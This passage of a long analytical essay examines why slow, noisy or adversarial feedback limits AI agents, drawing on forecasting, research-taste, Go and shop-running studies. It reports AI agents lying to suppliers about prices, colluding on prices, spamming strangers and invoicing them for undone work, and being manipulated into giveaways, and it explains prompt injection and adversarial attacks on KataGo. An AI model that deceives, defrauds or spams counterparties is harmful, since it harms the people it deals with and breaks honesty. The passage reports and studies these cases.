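These problems often occur together. Slow feedback tends to be noisy too, because more things can affect the result before it arrives, and reducing noise usually requires paying for more tests.

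An agent can use feedback at two points. During training, feedback supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. During a task, the agent can use feedback to decide which parts of its work to keep and which to redo. An agent can have one kind of feedback without the other. A developer who trains a model on old exam questions has the answer key, but the model doesn't have it in the exam. An agent that never trained on packaging can still ask the warehouse to drop a box and report what happened.

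### Why easy checking helps twice

A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei generalizes from tasks like this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both possible and easy to verify.

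Wei calls a task easy to verify when everyone agrees what a good solution is, and a developer can check solutions in seconds, many at once, with a check that closely tracks real quality. It also helps if the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them, though a developer can make up for a pass-or-fail check by averaging its results over many examples. People can often make a task easier to verify by preparing something in advance, such as an answer key or a good set of software tests. Other tasks allow no such preparation. For example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

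Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of those benchmarks are easy to verify. But Wei also notes that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular. The benchmark results therefore show that AI gets good at tasks that are easy to check, but give much less evidence about other tasks, which hardly anyone has measured.

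Ryan Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research in April 2026, extended the argument to what happens after training. (SWE stands for software engineering.) An agent whose work is easy to check can first write a set of tests, then spend days improving its program against them. If it makes a bad decision, a test fails and it tries something else. On other kinds of work, agents make equally silly mistakes but have a hard time noticing them.

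Greenblatt estimated that the 50% time horizon of early 2026 models was about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks than on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had expected a factor of about four, and thought well over 100 was plausible. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the best models at the time, at about 12 hours. Twenty times that is 240 hours, or six working weeks, near the bottom of Greenblatt's range of a month to several years.

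The estimate is a judgment based on a few large projects, some of them Greenblatt's own. In two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth after Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing guidance. The code was poor, and the agents tended to stop too early. On an AI research task that involved improving something already well optimized, the same setup made a few days to a little over a week of progress, mostly by tweaking.

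The figure of 20 also covers a narrow class of work. Greenblatt left out tasks that need new ideas, tasks that involve looking at a screen, and tasks that are expensive to check, such as changing how a company trains its largest models. Most research at AI companies is outside this class. The figure is a 50% time horizon, and Greenblatt expected the 90% horizon on the same tasks to be only hours or days even at the end of 2026.

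Greenblatt suspected that performance drops a lot from tasks the agent can check itself to tasks only the developer can check, and much less from there to tasks nobody can check easily. METR's tasks partly support this. A program scores all of them, so a developer could train a model on similar tasks, but the agent often can't tell how well it is doing. If a score for the developer were all that mattered, the gap between METR's tasks and Greenblatt's should be small. However, Greenblatt thought part of the gap arose because the METR tasks that models still fail are not typical software work.

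*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed AI research team, measures how agents use feedback while they work. Its 134 tasks range from scientific modeling to legal documents and took human experts an average of 57 hours each. Agents get at least 12 hours and two feedback loops. In the fast loop, they run their own tests or simulations as often as they like. In the slower loop, they submit their work to a separate judge, which applies hidden tests or grading criteria and returns a score or a diagnosis. They can keep working while they wait. The judge is there because an agent that sees only its own tests may produce work that passes those tests but no others.

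Averaged over all the tasks, an agent's best score so far follows a smooth curve:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time spent, $S_{\max}$ the ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ the time at which the agent reaches half of it, and $\beta$ the steepness. If $t_{\text{mid}}$ were three hours and $\beta$ were 1, the agent would reach 80% of its ceiling after 12 hours and 94% after 48. Progress on single tasks is much less smooth, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Agents that kept their experience did better than agents that restarted several times, so they were learning during the run, not just benefiting from more attempts. The speed of this learning has roughly doubled every three months since September 2025.

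However, ByteDance chose tasks that allow steady improvement, and an agent can submit its work to the judge repeatedly within a single run, so the curve describes agents with good feedback.

### What noise costs

Suppose that 10% of the people who ask the furniture maker's online shop for a quote go on to buy, and that an agent designs a new page that would raise this to 12%. The shop shows each page to half of its customers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the pages are equally good, it needs about this many customers per page:

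$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Suppose a test compares two pages with buying rates of $p_1 = 0.10$ and $p_2 = 0.12$. To detect the difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each page needs about $n = 7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]/(p_1-p_2)^2$ customers, where the 7.84 comes from the 80% and the 5%. This gives $7.84 \times 0.1956 / 0.0004$, or about 3,800. If each page gets 100 customers a month, the test takes over three years.

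After one month, the worse page would be ahead about three times in ten. An improvement half as large would need about four times as many customers, because the formula squares the difference between the pages. But if the new page doubled sales from 10% to 20%, two months would be enough.

A faster agent doesn't help here. Even if it designed a thousand pages in a day, customers would arrive at the same rate, and each extra page would leave fewer of them for the others. A shop that only has to pick one page doesn't need to wait three years, since the page that is ahead after a few months is more likely than not the better one. But an agent that makes 50 such decisions in a row, each on a few months' data, will adopt many changes that did nothing or made things worse, and it won't know which ones.

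### Which choice deserves the credit

The credit assignment problem is the problem of working out which of many earlier actions caused a result. Suppose a negotiation consists of 20 choices, each between an option that raises the final cost by $100 and one that lowers it by $100. The better option then saves $200 compared with the worse one. If the agent could see the effect of each choice separately, trying both options once would show which was better.

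The agent usually sees only the final cost. If it makes the other 19 choices at random, they typically move that cost by about $436 in either direction (√19 × $100), which makes it hard to see the $200 difference made by the choice being tested. By the same kind of calculation as for the web pages, the agent needs about 75 negotiations with each version of that choice to detect the difference. With 200 choices instead of 20, it needs about 780 with each version.

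Delay makes this worse because it gives factors unrelated to the agent time to affect the result. If the final cost becomes clear only after six months, and changes in the price of cardboard typically move it by another $1,000 in that time, the number rises from 75 to about 470.

The simplest kind of reinforcement learning makes every step of a successful attempt more likely, including the foolish ones, without trying to work out who or what deserves the credit. This works eventually because foolish steps turn up more often in failures. The agent can learn about all 20 choices from the same attempts, but it needs a great many. A developer can run thousands of software tasks overnight, but a furniture maker that renegotiates its box contract once a year would need 150 years to try each version of a choice 75 times.

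### When experience teaches people

People have the same trouble. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes "kind" learning environments, where people get prompt and accurate feedback, from "wicked" ones, where feedback is missing, late or misleading. (Rittel and Webber use "wicked" differently.) One of Hogarth's examples is a New York doctor of the early twentieth century who was famous for recognizing typhoid before the symptoms appeared. The doctor was infecting patients by feeling their tongues without washing between beds, so the predictions came true and seemed to confirm the doctor's skill.

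Daniel Kahneman, who had spent a career documenting errors in human judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied the fire commanders, expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but in a joint 2009 article they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition can be trusted only when the situation has regular patterns, so that cues predict what will happen, and the expert has had long practice with good feedback. The nurses who spotted infections in newborn babies met both conditions, since they soon learned from laboratory tests whether they were right. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts meet neither. Kahneman and Klein also noted that formulas often beat experts where patterns are weak, because a formula applies a weak cue the same way every time.

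John Sterman's experiments at MIT isolate the effect of delay. In the "beer game", reported in 1989, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery, and each orders from the next. Beer arrives about four weeks after a player orders it. Customer demand changes only once, when it rises from four cases a week to eight in the fifth week and stays there. Players still produced large swings between shortages and overflowing warehouses, and on average their costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

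Most of the damage came from players failing to allow for beer that was already on its way. When they ran short, they ordered more, saw nothing arrive, and ordered more again. Afterwards, many blamed the customers for buying erratically.

A buyer of cardboard boxes can make this mistake, but software that keeps a list of open orders won't. Some of the harm from delay therefore comes from the limits of human memory and attention, which there is no reason to expect a machine to share. Better memory doesn't solve the credit assignment problem, because the result itself contains too little information.

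### A delay that is already over

If delayed feedback blocks learning, AI should struggle to learn to forecast the news. The outcome of an election or a court case may take months to arrive, and it is only weak evidence of whether the forecast was sensible, since events given a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, avoided the wait for outcomes by using events that had already happened. They wrote roughly 5,000 yes-or-no questions from news published between July 2024 and January 2025, and showed the model only articles from before each question's date. All the outcomes came after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorized them. A separate AI model with access to later news looked up what had happened.

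For each question, the model made four forecasts during training. Each forecast's reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to what actually happened, and training compared that reward with the average of the four. Suppose the event happened and the forecasts were 90%, 70%, 60% and 40%. The logarithms are −0.11, −0.36, −0.51 and −0.92, with an average of −0.47, so the first forecast scores 0.37 above the average and the last 0.44 below it. Training then makes all the reasoning behind the 90% forecast more likely and all the reasoning behind the 40% forecast less likely. Because all four forecasts are about the same event, a surprising outcome lowers all their rewards, and comparing them with their average removes part of the effect of luck.

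Turtel and colleagues tested the model on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting website. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, for which lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.247 before the training and 0.179 afterwards. After the training, it also beat a model about seven times its size that hadn't had this training.

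The method suits questions that take weeks or months to settle, because outcomes have to fall after the model's training data ends. Practicing on ten-year forecasts would mean waiting for most of the ten years, since otherwise the model would already know much of what happened along the way. The method also depends on the forecast having no effect on the event. *FutureSim* (2026) replays past news day by day to test how well agents revise their forecasts, and found that leading agents were not very good at it. It has the same restriction, since the record contains only what did happen. For example, a file of old negotiations shows how the supplier answered the emails that the buyer sent, but not how it would have answered a different email.

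Competitions show how far AI forecasting has come. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or "bots". A bot team's score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the logarithm of its probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the averages:

| Period | Bots' score against professionals |
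|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means when the professionals gave 60% to what happened, the bots typically gave about 49%. At −0.26, the bots would have given 59.8%. This summer's difference is far too small to distinguish from luck, but individual professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots together.

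On ForecastBench, a separate test, several AI systems had also become statistically indistinguishable from "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. That comparison is less reliable, partly because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Some of the questions also come from prediction markets, and a separate analysis found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard did worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it.

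It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from training on outcomes. The leading Metaculus bots in spring 2026 mostly used OpenAI's general-purpose models with added news searches. If much of their skill came from general training on subjects with faster feedback, then slow feedback in one field matters less than verifier's law suggests, as long as models can learn related skills elsewhere.

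### Expensive experiments

Choosing which experiment to run next usually involves expensive feedback, because each attempt uses money or machine time. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI models are good at this, using eight open-ended AI research tasks they wrote, such as selecting data for training a language model. The model being tested only designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI agent, the same one for every model, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one AI chip for 40 hours.

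Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computing models and human experts needed to reach the same result. A model that needed 20 hours of computing where the expert needed 40 had a multiplier of 2. The researchers recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task without AI help, and compared the models with the best human attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

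In the spring, Greenblatt estimated that AI was at least several years from matching top human experts at using expensive resources efficiently. TasteVal doesn't quite refute this, because the two or three experts recruited per task weren't necessarily the best in the field. Its tasks were also deliberately easy to check, with scoring that usually took under ten minutes and had little noise. But the models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, so Greenblatt's estimate already looks too long for research of this kind. The models' final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, so most of the recent gain is in reaching a good result sooner.

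Four of the tasks also had a version in which the model got no score while it worked and no description of how the final score was calculated. This roughly halved the multiplier, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for Opus 4.5, though with four tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts were not given this version, so their performance might have dropped as much. The models built their own test in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, which often predicted the real score badly. An agent without feedback can therefore create some, but the quality of that feedback depends on how well the agent guesses what matters.

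The most successful experts began by measuring how much a result varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 handled noise poorly because it rarely repeated experiments. This mistake resembles GPT-6 Astra's in the pilot experiment at Epoch AI, where it reported blank answers as a finding. Repeating experiments to measure noise is standard advice in statistics courses, so it should be easier to teach than most kinds of judgment.

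When an experiment is too expensive to run, a developer can try to predict its result. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier results. The best models closed about half the gap between the error of a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the smallest error that noise allows. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses such predictions as a training reward. Scoring a proposed improvement to a language model normally requires training that model again. In this paper, another model predicts the gain using records of real experiments, so each score takes one query. As with human approval, the model being trained will learn to propose improvements that the predictor overrates.

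### Expensive to check, or impossible to check

The phrase "hard to verify" covers tasks that have little in common. One list that circulates among AI safety researchers has nine kinds. A reader who commented on it expects AI to take over the merely expensive ones much sooner than the rest. Bowkis and colleagues use a different distinction. Experts reliably agree on whether someone has done a "crisp" task correctly, as with a mathematical proof. On a "fuzzy" task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, reasonable experts may disagree. The two distinctions can be combined:

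| | Cheap to check | Expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Crisp | Which of ten written offers is cheapest | Whether a box survives two years in a damp warehouse |
| Fuzzy | Whether the web form looks trustworthy | Whether the company should depend on a single supplier |

Money solves the problem in the top right corner. The furniture maker can put 50 boxes in a damp room, or pay a laboratory to speed up the aging. In the bottom right corner, more money only buys more opinions. After ten years with a single supplier, people could still argue about whether two suppliers would have been better.

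*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts delay directly into the cost of human checking:

$$c_H = w \cdot \frac{t_{fb}}{S_{nm}}$$

Here $w$ is the wage, $t_{fb}$ the time until feedback arrives, and $S_{nm}$ the human skill available for work that is hard to measure. The cost is proportional to the delay and inversely proportional to the skill. The formula overstates the cost of simple waiting, because nobody has to watch the boxes for two years. It fits better where a person has to keep track of the work until the result comes in. If feedback never arrives, the delay is infinite and no amount of skill lowers the cost.

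A scientific field can get by for a long time with poor feedback if its mistakes do little harm. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light traveled through an invisible substance called the aether. Experiments eventually corrected them, and the only harm was a delay of some decades. This kind of correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about research on whether an advanced AI system is safe, because settling the question would mean releasing the system and seeing what it does.

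Some tasks may look impossible to check only because nobody has yet made a decent attempt. A researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce a 2018 experiment in which two programs, one of them lying, argue over what digit an image shows. The two take turns revealing one pixel to a third program, the judge, which sees only six pixels in all. The researcher wrote down 14 requirements for a correct version and gave each model three tries.

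Nearly every model before GPT-5 failed when graded only on whether its attempt worked, so the ability seems to appear suddenly. Counting the requirements each attempt met shows steady improvement from GPT-3.5 onward. GPT-3's code was so bad that a grader could hardly have ranked one attempt above another. GPT-4.1 and o3 got almost everything right except for details such as a missing minus sign, which made the lying program help its opponent. Reinforcement learning would have struggled in 2023 because all the attempts were equally bad, and a developer might reasonably but wrongly have concluded that it could never teach this task.

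This is a single, clearly defined task with three attempts per model. The researcher could list 14 requirements because a correct version of the experiment already existed. The argument applies well to work that somebody has done properly before, which includes much of what people are paid to do. It applies less well to the supplier negotiation. An experienced buyer could list requirements for that too, such as asking for a second quote and not revealing the deadline, but an agent could meet all of them and still pay too much.

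## Opponents and counterparties who react

The box supplier's representative reads each of the buyer's emails and adjusts. Unlike the previous two components of messiness, unclear goals and slow results, a counterparty may deliberately look for an agent's weak points to exploit.

Suppose the furniture maker's online shop has an agent that answers refund requests, and it wrongly approves 2% of the possible wordings of a request it should refuse. If a thousand ordinary customers each make such a request once, in their own words, about 20 will get a refund. A fraudster tries one wording after another, needs 50 tries on average to find one that works, and then reuses it. Out of a thousand requests, the fraudster gets about 950 refunds.

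Most evaluations measure something like the first quantity below, while the fraudster cares about the second:

$$\text{average loss} = \sum_x P(x)\,L(x) \qquad \text{worst-case loss} = \max_x L(x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is how often ordinary customers use wording $x$, and $L(x)$ is what the shop loses when they do. Rare mistakes hardly affect the average, but a fraudster can make a rare mistake common. If the agent approved only 0.2% of bad wordings, a tenth of its current rate, ordinary customers would get 2 undeserved refunds instead of 20, but the fraudster would still get about 570.

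This assumes that a wording that works once will work again. If the agent made its mistakes at random, the fraudster would get 20 refunds like everyone else. Language models are somewhere in between, since their answers depend on the wording but also vary from one run to the next. The shop can also limit each customer to three tries, which leaves the fraudster a 6% chance of finding a wording that works, though opening more accounts would raise that chance.

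### Games that a program can play against itself

Opposition and hidden information don't by themselves stop machines from performing well. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and by 2019 programs had beaten leading professionals at Go and at poker, where players hide their cards and bluff.

All three games have fixed, known rules, so a program can learn them through self-play, which means playing copies of itself. The Go program KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search that uses the network to look ahead. Training adjusts the network to copy the moves the search favored and to predict the winner. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to copy. The opponent is always about as strong as the program, and a new game takes only computing time.

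In theory, an idealized form of self-play in games like these ends in a strategy that nobody can exploit. A strategy's exploitability is the most an opponent could win against it on average, minus the most they could win against perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, picking each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. If a player instead picks rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 per game.

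Nobody can calculate a Go program's exploitability, because Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. Researchers can only attack the program and see how much they win, which shows that its exploitability is at least that high.

### How weak players beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When searching ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

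The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Its training took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass early and trained a second attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. The second attacker won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat any human.

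Both attackers beat KataGo but lose to amateurs, even though KataGo beats those amateurs. Human experts also learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer began adding examples of the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against the improved versions. They also built their own version over nine rounds, alternately improving the attacker and the defender.

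| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defense | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on examples | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on more examples | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |

The defenses helped, especially when KataGo searched deeply. After nine rounds, it beat every earlier attacker almost every time. But a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much computing still won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that people find easy to handle, so KataGo seems to have learned the particular examples rather than the general idea.

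Tseng and colleagues replaced the type of neural network that KataGo uses, and ring attacks still worked. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself never faces an opponent who would do something so odd. They reached this explanation by elimination and didn't test it directly.

These attackers could run KataGo as often as they liked, an advantage most opponents lack. The box supplier can't replay its negotiation with the furniture maker. But if thousands of its customers used the same AI model to buy boxes, the supplier would face nearly the same buyer each time and could practice on a rented copy between negotiations.

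### Bargaining with a known right answer

Self-play is much harder to arrange for a negotiation, because the simulation has to include what the supplier wants. Two copies of a model can practice bargaining with each other at length, but they may only get good at bargaining against copies of themselves.

Researchers can at least score a negotiation in an experiment, because they set both sides' limits and can tell who did well. Suppose they tell the player acting as the supplier to accept no less than $0.90 a box, and the player acting as the furniture maker to pay no more than $1.20. Any price in between is better for both than no deal, and a price of $1.00 gives the buyer 20 of the 30 cents available. Negotiating a second issue can increase that total. If faster payment is worth 6 cents a box to the supplier and costs the buyer 2 cents, agreeing to it adds 4 cents for the two to share.

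Automated negotiation is much older than language models. As *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) recounts, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings proposed strategies in 1998 that calculate the next offer from the deadline and the other side's behavior. A simple version that uses only the deadline is

$$\text{offer}(t) = p_0 + (p_{\max} - p_0)\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{k}$$

where $p_0$ is the opening offer, $p_{\max}$ the buyer's limit, $T$ the deadline, and $k$ how long the buyer holds firm. With an opening offer of $0.80, a limit of $1.20 and ten days, a buyer with $k = 1$ offers $1.00 on day five, and one with $k = 4$ offers about $0.83. Either way, a supplier who has worked out the formula will stall until day ten and get $1.20. A fixed rule for conceding can be reasonable against most suppliers and hopeless against one who knows it.

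*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes an international competition in which people wrote and refined instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with each other. Warmth, dominance and planning all affected the results, much as research on human negotiators would predict. Because both sides were AI models, the competition can't show how they would do against an experienced sales representative.

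### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

In spring 2025, Anthropic let a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the company's chat system, while staff at Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, did the physical work.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop lost money. Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused requests for dangerous items, but employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When an employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

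Claudius also missed easy profits. For example, someone offered it $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells for $15 online, and it didn't take the opportunity. No one was trying to trick it in that case, so some of its trouble came from poor business sense, which better models and tools might fix.

In Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had software for tracking customers, could always see what its stock had cost, and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic thought forcing Claudius to follow procedures was one of the most useful changes, but it changed many things at once. It also noticed that employees had grown tired of pressing for discounts, so part of the improvement may have come from easier customers.

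Customers who still wanted to exploit the shop found new ways. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the shop's AI chief executive, and Claudius ended up announcing that a human employee had become the chief executive. Another nearly got it to agree to a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids.

Anthropic then gave reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* their own shop to attack. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), they talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its inventory. One reporter forged board meeting notes to make it look as if the board had suspended all for-profit sales.

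Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful makes them act like a friend who wants to be nice. This would be a good trait in most of a shopkeeper's conversations, but the shop loses money to the few customers who notice it, and those customers keep coming back.

### Simulated suppliers and real strangers

Andon Labs also simulates the job in *Vending-Bench 2*, where an agent gets $500 and a vending machine and is scored on its bank balance after a simulated year. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or advertise one thing and deliver another. Deliveries arrive late, suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The highest-scoring agents work steadily through the year and get good prices by haggling or finding better suppliers.

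GPT-6 Astra led *Vending-Bench 2* in September 2026 with an average of $15,515, and the best score had been rising by about $822 a month. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, about four times as much. If the best score kept rising at the same monthly rate, it would reach that level in almost five years. But few trends in AI have stayed that steady, and the human figure is an estimate, not the result of an actual attempt.

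Rival machines make the job harder. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares how three models did alone, over six runs each, and competing with one another at the same location, over four:

| Model | Alone | Competing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

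Some of the drop must come from sharing customers, which would happen even if the rivals never changed their prices. In earlier games, the models also tried to coordinate. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol proposing a minimum price to its rivals and soon selling below it.

All three models in the newer test lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched the invented price. The lie worked in a simulation that resets after each run. A real distributor might ask to see an invoice, or remember the lie when negotiating the next contract.

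Real customers are harder to win than simulated ones. In Vending-Bench's simulation, sales depend on factors such as the price, the season and the weather. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses online. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business got $1,000, a bank account and a browser, and that the models couldn't get human help or send unsolicited messages to strangers. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money, and together they had made 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, mostly because it spent so little. Three days is too short to judge a business, but it was long enough to show that opening a website doesn't by itself bring in buyers.

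The results can be worse without a ban on unsolicited messages. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven agents $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned any revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, and it responded by invoicing strangers for over $12,000 of work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained publicly. The providers and the recipient were counterparties too, but neither agent seems to have planned for them.

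The longer-running café in Stockholm that Andon Labs has put under an AI manager isn't thriving either. It makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days the AI model costs at least as much to run as the café takes in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*). The poor results might be due more to the café than to the manager, since nobody ran the same café with a person in charge.

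ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* describes a partial answer to this problem from Andon Labs, which copies a real business into a simulation at a particular moment and runs it forward from there as many times as it likes. The copy can be reset, unlike the real business, but its customers are simulated from that moment on.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

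An opponent can manipulate an agent without talking to it, by planting text in a web page, email or document that the agent will read while working for someone else. This is called prompt injection, and it works when the agent treats the text as an instruction. For example, a supplier could put a sentence in its price list that is meant for the buyer's agent. Language models receive their user's orders and the documents they read as one stream of text, so they have to learn which parts to obey.

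Attack rates show the same gap between average and worst case that the refund agent did. In November 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's tests, reported results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. An attacker succeeded about 5% of the time with one try, about 34% with ten tries and 63% with a hundred. If every try had an independent 5% chance, a hundred would almost always be enough, so some targets evidently withstood repeated attempts, though most did not. The model has had several successors, so these figures are out of date, but a single-try rate will understate the danger for any model that people can attack repeatedly.

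### Colleagues react too

Most people who deal with an agent aren't trying to beat it. Customers rephrase a question that the agent misunderstood, and colleagues fill in what it forgot. But an agent trained by self-play, meaning practice with copies of itself, can still fail to cooperate with people. If two copies of a program practice passing each other in a corridor, they may both learn to keep left, and the program will then walk into a person who keeps right. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues at Berkeley found this sort of failure in a cooking game, where agents trained by self-play did much worse with people than with their own copies. Agents trained with a model of human players did better with people.

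Anthropic also tested whether one AI could supervise another in its shop. An agent called Seymour Cash acted as chief executive, setting sales targets for Claudius, the agent running the shop, and approving its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop money just as discounts did. On some nights the two agents spent hours exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

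Anthropic notes that Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. A third agent, which designed custom T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful, probably because it had a separate job. This is one shop, with no comparison run without a chief executive, but like KataGo's trouble with its own copies, it suggests that a second agent helps less when it runs on the same model as the first.

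Human staff also adapt to an AI boss. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna, an agent that runs a shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs. Luna wrote a policy on lateness, forgot it, and dismissed a worker only after someone reminded it of its own rules. By then the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. An employee who is late a few times without hearing about it can reasonably conclude that the rule doesn't matter, and so can their coworkers.

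## Knowledge that is not written down

The shop that Luna managed had a written lateness policy, but Luna's actions gave the workers good reason to conclude that the policy didn't matter. Someone who relied only on the shop's documents would have got this wrong. Every workplace depends partly on such tacit knowledge.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, made the idea famous in 1966 when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was recognizing faces. Most people can spot a friend in a crowd, but few could describe the friend well enough for a stranger to find them.

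In 2014, the economist David Autor named this "Polanyi's paradox" and used it to explain why computers had made little progress on the tasks that he, Levy and Murnane had called nonroutine in 2003. His examples ranged from breaking an egg on the edge of a bowl to writing a persuasive paragraph.

### Why people leave things out

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins argues that Polanyi made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is. Collins distinguishes three kinds, which usually occur together and feel the same to a person who lacks them.

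Relational tacit knowledge is unwritten "for no deep reason". Somebody may be keeping a secret, or may not realize what the other person needs to hear. Collins came across it in the early 1970s while studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser, a story retold in Collins and Thorne's *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026). The circuit included a heavy capacitor about as big as a car battery, and people who worked from the diagram naturally put it on the bench. Their lasers didn't work. Groups with a working laser hung the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode, which kept the connecting wire short. A long wire has too much inductance, meaning that it resists sudden changes in current. Builders could copy the frame without knowing this, and the inductance explanation became common knowledge only later.

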